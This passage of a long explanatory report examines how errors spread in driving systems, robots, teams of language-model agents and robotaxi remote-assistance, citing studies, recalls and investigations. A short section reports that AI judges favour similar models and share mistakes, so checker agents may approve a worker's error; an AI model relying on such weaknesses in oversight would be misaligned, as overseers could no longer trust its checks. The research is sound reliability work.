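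The number of reports doesn't give a crash rate, and FSD can be on during a crash it didn't cause. Federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal 2026 crash in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such cases.

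Waymo's figures are clearer. *From the road* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles. The result can't be compared fairly with FSD's record, because an FSD driver can prevent a crash or cause one. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, so a difference in safety might have nothing to do with how engineers trained the software.

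Tesla's driverless taxis would make a better comparison, but there is still little evidence on them. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 of these taxis. It records a petition supported by three videos and lists no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. A fair test would compare both designs using the same sensors, training data and roads, with no human to intervene.

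### Do cascades disappear inside one model?

A single learned model probably avoids some of the chain's failures. At Tempe, the system discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time it changed her label. A UniAD query doesn't depend on a label in that way, so it could keep tracking her sideways movement even while the system was unsure what she was.

UniAD can still lose an object's history, though. In Hu and colleagues' tests, its tracker switched objects' identities 906 times, compared with 3,822 times for an earlier tracker, MUTR3D.

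End-to-end training also can't restore information that never reached the sensors. When glare blinds the cameras, it can cause the driving model to lose the car ahead and also keep the warning software from detecting the problem. The failure then spreads beyond the network to the driver, who was supposed to be the backup but gets no useful warning.

Errors inside the network are harder to trace than errors in a traditional chain. A traditional planner receives information about road users only through the object list, so a log of that list records everything the planner was given about them. UniAD's planner also draws directly on the grid, so a log of the objects alone would be incomplete. Hu and colleagues found cases where the tracker missed objects but the planned path was still reasonable, presumably because the grid held enough information about them.

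The same route makes the list less useful as evidence. Some of the drivers who complained to NHTSA said their Tesla had shown the wrong colour for a traffic light. In an end-to-end model, the display may come from a separate branch of the network, so a correct display doesn't prove that the same information reached the part that chose the path. If a car shows a red light correctly and drives through it anyway, the fault doesn't necessarily lie in planning.

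Investigators can still experiment by rerunning a simulated scene without the cyclist. If the path stays the same, the cyclist had no effect on it, but the test can't show where inside the network the information was lost. This method resembles the repairs that Nushi and colleagues made to the caption system, except that investigators change the input instead of one component's output.

### Robots that follow written instructions

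The same problem arises with *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movement commands for a robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. It started as a model that answered questions about images, then learned to output robot movements as strings of numbers.

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for the red cup and it picks up the blue one. In a chain, engineers could check whether the detector confused the colours or the planner chose the wrong object. With a single model, they have to change the task and watch what the robot does.

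| Change | Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the blue cup | The robot makes the same movement | The instruction has little effect |
| Swap the two cups | The robot reaches for the same place | It is repeating a movement from its training |
| Improve the lighting | The robot picks up the red cup | Poor light hid the difference in colour |

Engineers need to repeat each test many times, because a robot may pick the right cup by chance. If the model can still answer questions, they could also ask it which cup is red. But a correct answer wouldn't prove that the colour influenced the movement, just as showing a traffic light correctly on a car's display doesn't prove that the light influenced the car's path.

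A single model can also produce a cascade over time. If the robot grips the cup slightly off centre, the cup tilts, and the next camera image shows a situation that may be rare in the training data. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and the robot may squeeze harder or spill hot coffee on the person beside it. A guard that limits grip force can prevent some of that harm without identifying the cup, but it won't stop the spill.

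## From 2023: how errors spread in teams of language-model agents

While carmakers were merging separate components into one model, developers of software agents were splitting jobs among several language models with different roles. From 2023, they could do this with frameworks such as AutoGen, MetaGPT and CAMEL, which are ready-made software for building teams of agents. One agent might write code while another reviewed it. Part of the appeal was reliability, because language models state false things fluently, but an agent that reads another's work can point out errors in it. A route planner can't do that with a list of objects. If the agents made different mistakes, a team could catch most of them.

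Teams of agents worked well on short, self-contained problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites results on a set of small programming exercises in which teams kept improving as they grew, reaching 89% with five agents. Longer jobs, in which agents act on the results of one another's actions, were harder.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri and colleagues made the best-known catalogue of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did, from seven frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection grew to 1,642 traces, which a language model labelled. The catalogue has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

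- In failures of system design, an agent departs from its task or role, or nothing tells the team when to stop.
- In failures between agents, one ignores what another has told it, or the conversation restarts or drifts away from the task.
- In failures of verification, nobody checks the result properly, or the check itself is wrong.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, apparently from an early version with just over 200 traces. *Maat* (2026), which proposes a system of automatic checks for agent teams, warns that the percentages changed between versions. The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails. Newer models have surpassed the ones in these traces, and the proportions have probably shifted again.

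The categories have lasted better than the percentages. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models would not remove all 14 failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures among agents that had to agree on probabilities. In one case, the agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, they worked in a chain, and the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

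The catalogue covers teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the catalogue's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't happen in these teams, but new ones occur, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability the team needs.

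### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues tested whether a single agent would do better than a team, which a list of failures can't show. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every combination the same tools and instructions. Teams and single agents could also read and write about the same total amount of text, so a team had to divide that amount among its members.

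The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, and the agents in a *decentralised* team debate in rounds. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but lets the workers message one another. The table shows the share of tasks each completed and the change relative to the single agent.

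| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Working in a command line | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
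| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The financial questions were easy to split among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not split up this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. Messages about this division used up much of the budget.

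Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the change was −0.3%. Extra agents tended to hurt when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better models now exist, so if the 45% rule still holds, a single agent should be the better choice on more tasks. But the equal computing budgets exclude one practical reason for using a team, which is to apply more computation to a problem than one agent can use well. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

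### What "17 times" measures

The study's most quoted figures are for *error amplification*, the growth of errors as work passes between agents, measured here against a single agent. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, and a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as many.

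The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level* measures. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text that the agents produced, as the extra work caused by failures of coordination. They define *task-level* amplification separately, as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply even less for most teams. For independent teams, the ratio is

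(1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 ÷ 0.534 ≈ 1.18.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Decentralised teams had almost twice the trace-level amplification of centralised ones but failed slightly fewer tasks. Trace-level amplification also had no significant effect on success in the study's statistical model, which accounted for other features of the teams. It may be a useful measure of wasted effort, but it poorly predicts how often a user gets a wrong result.

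Orchestrators did prevent some errors. Single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But hybrid teams, which communicated more, misunderstood messages or lost track of who was doing what in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

These averages don't show how one agent's mistake becomes the whole team's. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim from agent to agent, using equations like those for an epidemic. The model needs three quantities:

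- s, the probability that a given agent currently relies on the claim
- β (beta), the *adoption rate*, which is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim makes its reader rely on it too
- δ (delta), the *recovery rate*, which is the chance that an agent relying on the claim drops it in the next round

Suppose an agent reads messages from two others, both of which rely on the claim. If it judges the messages independently, it resists both with probability (1 − β)², so it adopts the claim with probability 1 − (1 − β)². When it is uncertain whether a sender j relies on the claim, the factor for that sender becomes 1 − βsⱼ. For an agent i that reads any number of others, this gives

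next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product of (1 − βsⱼ) over every agent j that i reads].

The first part is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't rely on the claim before but does now.

At the start, every s is small. Multiplying two small numbers gives a negligible one, so the equation reduces to

next sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + β × (sum of sⱼ over every agent j that i reads).

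To apply this to the whole team, Xie and colleagues write down who reads whom as a matrix A, a square table with a 1 where agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. The *spectral radius* of the matrix, ρ(A), measures the strength of the connections. It is the factor by which those connections multiply the claim's presence in each round once the pattern of spread has settled down. The claim's overall presence then changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. It grows if that factor is above 1, which means

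β × ρ(A) > δ.

In words, a rare false claim spreads if the adoption rate times the connection strength exceeds the recovery rate.

### A mesh of five agents, and a chain

In a mesh, every agent reads every other. With five agents, each reads four, so if all of them have the same small s, the sum in the equation is 4s and the connection strength is 4. Xie and colleagues ran such a mesh and found that an adoption rate of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025 fitted its behaviour best. The test is then

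0.37 × 4 = 1.48 > 0.025,

so the claim spreads. If one agent certainly relies on it at the start, the full equation puts the average across the team at 20% to begin with, then 49%, 78% and 92% after one, two and three rounds. The spread slows only because few agents are left to persuade.

Making these agents better at dropping false claims would not bring the team below the threshold, because the recovery rate is a probability and can't exceed 1, and the left-hand side is already 1.48. The designer would have to use fewer connections or make the agents much harder to persuade. At the fitted recovery rate, the adoption rate would have to fall below 0.025 ÷ 4, or about 0.006.

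The threshold test strangely predicts that a false claim will not take off in a one-way chain, where each of the five agents reads only the one before it. A claim moves one place along per round and stops at the fifth agent. No agent ever receives its own mistake back, so the connections can't multiply the claim indefinitely and the spectral radius is zero. The left-hand side is therefore zero whatever the adoption rate.

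Yet errors do pass down chains. The adoption rate that fitted the chain was 0.92. Even if each agent gets only one chance to adopt the claim, it survives all four hand-offs with probability

0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72.

In a separate test by Xie and colleagues, 89% of the agents in a four-agent chain built with the framework LangChain ended up relying on a planted claim.

The mathematics is correct, but the threshold shows only whether a claim can sustain itself by circulating. A claim in a chain can't, so it eventually disappears. But at the chain's fitted recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent has an even chance of still relying on the claim after 138 rounds, far longer than the five-round experiment. For a chain, designers should ignore the threshold and multiply the chances that the claim passes through each hand-off.

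Xie and colleagues measured the fitted rates by planting a meaningless codeword and counting an agent as having adopted it if the agent repeated it. The rates therefore need caution, because an agent may copy a codeword much more readily than it accepts a false statement, or less readily.

Their tests on six frameworks were more realistic. They planted an outdated notice about moving a data source, and in five of the six frameworks every agent eventually relied on it, even in teams with a reviewer. But they had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. The result shows how far an error spreads once an agent has accepted it, but provides little evidence of how often agents accept errors.

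How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In teams built around an orchestrator, a false claim that began with the orchestrator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another. An orchestrator can therefore limit how far a worker's mistake spreads to other workers.

### Filtering the messages

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that checks every message between the agents. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a small classifier compares each one with the claims the filter has already confirmed. The filter lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the filter blocks the whole message and returns it to the sender with the evidence, to be rewritten.

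Many claims do neither, and the filter has three settings for handling them. The fast setting passes them on with a warning. The balanced setting checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as an orchestrator, and the strict setting checks all of them. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three kinds of team and compared the filter with agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them.

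| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Fast filter | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced filter | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict filter | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost. The fast setting provided most of the benefit and used little more than a third as many tokens as the strict setting.

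The third column is there because a filter can keep false claims out of the result by stopping the work. An existing tool that judges whole messages kept the claim out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced anything usable. Xie and colleagues' filter still had to block false claims to work. When it only identified them, just 3% of runs ended free of the claim, about the same as with no filter.

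Some of the filter's outside evidence came from a knowledge base the researchers had built. A company may have no such store of correct answers for the questions it gives its agents. The filter also relies on whatever it has confirmed, so if it confirms one false claim, it may approve others that follow from it and block a true one that contradicts it.

A side test shows that overall accuracy can be the wrong basis for choosing a checker. On claims that people had labelled, the language model GPT-4o-mini was right 79% of the time and the filter's small classifier 71%. But GPT-4o-mini approved 20.5% of the claims that the evidence didn't support, while the classifier approved only 2.3%. The classifier doubts more true claims, which takes time, but it is less likely to let an error through.

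### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a method called REPA that can give a more detailed forecast. They run a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. They use many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent passes on the errors it receives, then combine the estimates along every route to the final answer.

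Take an invented team in which a researcher passes on 80% of an error to two analysts. One analyst passes on 50% of what it receives and the other 30%, and a writer carries 60% of each analyst's error into the report. The predicted error in the report is

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.38,

or 38% of the original. REPA does the same with four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevant material, because one kind can turn into another on the way. Since it follows each route to its end, it also works for one-way chains, where the threshold fails.

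Yu and colleagues tested the method on six team structures with three models from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean it ranked every condition correctly. A simpler method that left out the individual agents scored 0.47.

REPA can get the ranking right and still estimate size poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The method can help a designer choose between two team structures, but its predictions aren't accurate enough for a hospital to know how often the chosen one will be wrong.

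The measurements also depend on the observer. Its scores agreed well with those of two leading models on factual errors (0.87 out of 1) but less well on invented content (0.60). The main predictions used an earlier scoring procedure that this comparison didn't cover. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements for each agent, and a company would presumably have to repeat these after changing the model. The teams answered questions from supplied or retrieved text, so it isn't known how well the method works for agents that send payments or edit files.

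REPA may be more useful for repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled parts of a team, then used each method to choose one agent whose instructions they would restore. With REPA, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the intact team's 32%. In a related test, REPA identified the disabled agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most worked only 43% of the time, since an agent can behave badly just because it received bad input. Nushi and colleagues had the same difficulty with their caption system.

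### When agents correct one another

Agents can also use messages to correct one another. Kim and colleagues report that teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Teams whose members worked independently, without checks, made 4.6% more errors than single agents.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues followed individual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the third. Of the claims the researchers matched between one answer and the next, 54.6% had been corrected or weakened and 7.3% had become worse.

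Part of that improvement came from agents leaving information out. In 15.2% of cases the next agent deleted the claim or wrongly "corrected" a true statement, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. When a user needs one particular fact, such as a drug interaction, removing it can do as much harm as getting it wrong.

A bigger problem with the headline result is that the chains used three different models, apparently always in the same order. LLaMA-3-70B's published average score over the whole study, 0.272413, is exactly the final score of the three-agent chains, so it seems to have written every third answer and no others. GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first. The score may have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims even without seeing the earlier answers. Shuffling the order would have shown whether this was the cause.

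Discussion can also mislead an agent that was right at first, as happened to the minority in the forecasting example. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat the much simpler method of asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. To show that discussion helps, researchers therefore have to count both the answers it corrects and the right answers it makes wrong, and compare the net result with that of a plain vote.

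### Voters and checkers that make the same mistakes

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose all three give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, perhaps because the same false statement is common on the web. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only about 87% of the time. Adding voters that share this error can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. If the errors were independent, enough voters would bring it close to 100%.

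Language models share many errors, much as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

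That makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it looks, although 60% is not the chance that two models fail together. The figure also doesn't apply directly to long tasks, which can go wrong in many more ways. When models give different wrong answers, a vote can at least reveal the disagreement, and the system can ask a person.

Using different models doesn't remove the problem, and can introduce a weaker member. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. These tests measured success, not how many errors the models shared, so a mixture of equally strong models with different weaknesses might do better.

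Even agents with nothing else in common will fail together if they all receive the same bad input. Yu and colleagues inserted an error either into the material that every agent received or into the input of just one. When every agent received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one did, it fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. In these tests, the other agents could mostly compensate for one misinformed agent, but an error in the shared material was a common-cause failure that voting could not correct.

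*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities improve. If a worker agent misreads an ambiguous sentence in a contract, a checking agent built on a similar model may well misread it the same way and approve the result.

Designers can therefore gain more by giving the checker different evidence than by adding another opinion. The checker can run the code, repeat the calculation with ordinary software, or look up the customer's record instead of reading the worker's summary. *The Six Sigma Agent* relies on redundancy and consensus among agents, which is likely to help most with mistakes that only one agent makes. *Maat* instead applies fixed rules at each hand-off to check that required fields are present and that names and other details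 still match the earlier messages. These rules can also halt an agent that is no longer working properly.

Fixed rules can't verify that a number in a required field is correct. But convincing text doesn't make them less strict, and they can flag a missing allergy entry that three language-model reviewers have all overlooked.

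## From 2025: robotaxi fleets and the people who help them remotely

A robotaxi fleet has much the same weakness as a team of agents built on one model. Waymo had about 3,000 driverless cars at the end of 2025. They ran largely the same driving software, used the same maps and relied on the same pool of remote workers for help, so a problem with any of these could affect thousands of cars at once.

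Suppose that each of 3,000 cars has a 1 in 3,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet has one a day on average, and more than six on the same day only about once in 33 years. If all the failures come from one shared fault, all 3,000 cars fail on the same day, about once every eight years on average. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but no city has enough tow trucks or ambulances for 3,000 failures in a day.

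Real faults fall between these extremes, because a faulty car usually fails only in a particular situation, such as near a school bus. Still, one car's mistake is evidence about all the others. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 with the document *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, it had a single media report about one car in Atlanta. The agency judged that other incidents were very likely, given how far the fleet had driven.

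Shared control also lets a company respond faster than if it had to warn thousands of human drivers and rely on them all to comply. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

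### From a question to an answer

When a Waymo car needs advice from a remote worker, its request goes through these steps:

1. The software meets something it is unsure about and sends a question. It can be as narrow as whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software keeps working on the problem. Waymo told Senator Markey that it resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.
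3. A worker looks at the camera feeds and sensor data and replies.
4. The software compares the reply with its own information. If they conflict, it can ask for clarification or refuse the advice and stay where it is, as the newsletter Changing Lanes describes.

About half of the workers on duty are in the Philippines, and the others are in Arizona and Michigan. A separate team based in the United States handles collisions and talks to emergency services.

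In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before impact. It stopped in its lane, and a remote worker called 911 and later directed it to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In 2023, by contrast, Cruise's car had started to pull over before anyone could check for a person underneath.

Waymo says the software is always in charge. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that a worker who tells the software the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and notes that such an answer was involved in a reported Waymo mishap. The software can refuse advice, but this safeguard is weakest when it is most needed, because the software requests help when its own information is inadequate and may have little to check the answer against.

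A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and somewhat longer for its centres abroad. This delay hardly matters for a car that has already stopped, but it would matter more at Tesla, whose remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote advice.

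The wait for a free worker can be much longer, so it matters what the car does meanwhile. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach a worker in time. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he doesn't know what Waymo's cars do. The industry calls a car "level 4" if it never needs a person to take over within its operational design domain. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3.

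### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

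Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They said one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The SFCTA also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That would be about half of Waymo's fleet, which was spread over several cities, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars.

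The surge in requests that stalled the cars also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, so a firefighter who wanted a stalled car moved had to wait. Officials reported that one response took almost an hour.

A shortage of workers may not have been the only problem. Smith has seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers. Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith adds that the cars could have received no remote help if the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks.

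Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over. It has since updated the software with information about regional outages so that cars can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This should reduce the backlog in the next power cut but also removes a human check from many crossings.

### Ten workers and six hundred cars

All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The figures below are therefore invented.

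Suppose ten workers serve 600 cars and each answer takes a minute, so they can answer ten questions a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a question every two hours, which gives

600 ÷ 120 = 5 questions a minute.

Half the workers are busy on average. If the questions come independently, about 96% of them reach a free worker immediately.

Now a power cut darkens a third of the city. The 200 cars there each send a question every ten minutes of driving, while the other 400 drive as before:

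200 ÷ 10 + 400 ÷ 120 ≈ 23 questions a minute.

The workers can answer fewer than half of these, so a queue builds up. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. The queue levels off when the cars that are still moving send only ten a minute. If T is the number of minutes between a question and its answer, that happens when

200 ÷ (10 + T) + 400 ÷ (120 + T) = 10,

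which gives a T of about 18. With ten answers a minute and a wait of 18 minutes for each, about 180 cars are standing still at any moment. Around 50 of them are in districts where the traffic lights work, stuck behind the others in the queue.

| Situation | Time to an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 minute | 5 |
| Power cut | 18 minutes | 180 |
| Power cut, with 20 workers | 2 minutes | 40 |
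| Power cut, with cars in the dark area asking a quarter as often | Just over 1 minute | 10 |

Doubling the staff nearly solves the problem, but the ten extra workers would have little to do on any other day. Having the cars ask for help less often works even better here, and is roughly what Waymo chose. It is safe only if the software handles the dark junctions correctly without help. Answering the most urgent questions first wouldn't shorten the average wait, but it could sooner free a car that is blocking an ambulance.

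The example probably understates the trouble. A stalled car can block others, which then need help as well.

A pool of ten workers is enough on ordinary days only because the cars need help at different times. As with the redundancy calculation, the result no longer holds if a single cause affects many cars at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about one worker on duty for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 60 in this example. Yet at the hearing two weeks later, its representatives declined to give the ratio or say when they would have enough capacity to respond faster.

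### A new predictor and an old rule about buses

Three months before the power cut, a software update had caused a different shared failure. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. A car would slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on because the software wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus.

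Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had the features for priority vehicles, but they had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues used the phrase "changing anything changes everything" to warn of such effects.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

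The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating at times when students usually get on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

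Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly calculated that Waymo's record with stopped school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Any such comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered, which is much harder to count than violations.

### The answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The software sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

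This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its findings are preliminary, and the agency had not determined a probable cause. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, one of them right behind the Waymo car.

The car had stopped and asked for help, which the software with the original fault did not reliably do. The November update may therefore have fixed that fault but left another way for a car to pass a school bus.

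All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim, and it also asks whether the worker received outdated images. A lag of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the incident, because the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left.

The wording of the question may have made a mistake harder to catch. A worker would answer "No" whether they thought the vehicle was not a school bus or thought it was a school bus with its lights off. Two separate questions would have given the software more to compare with its own camera images.

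A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer. Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. That would add to the workload, but requests about school buses don't all arrive at once, as requests about dark traffic lights do. A second worker would help less if both saw the same blurred or blocked view.

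A Waymo car passed another Austin bus on 25 March while the bus was loading or unloading students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### The recall query of November 2026

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about three quarters of the cars the company owns. The agency said most of the school-bus incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

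A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that it could not check this claim, and that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

Without the total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and around six months of the school year remained after it. If the fleet had ten incidents a month before the fix and five a month afterwards, there would be 20 before and 30 after, so 60% would come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved.

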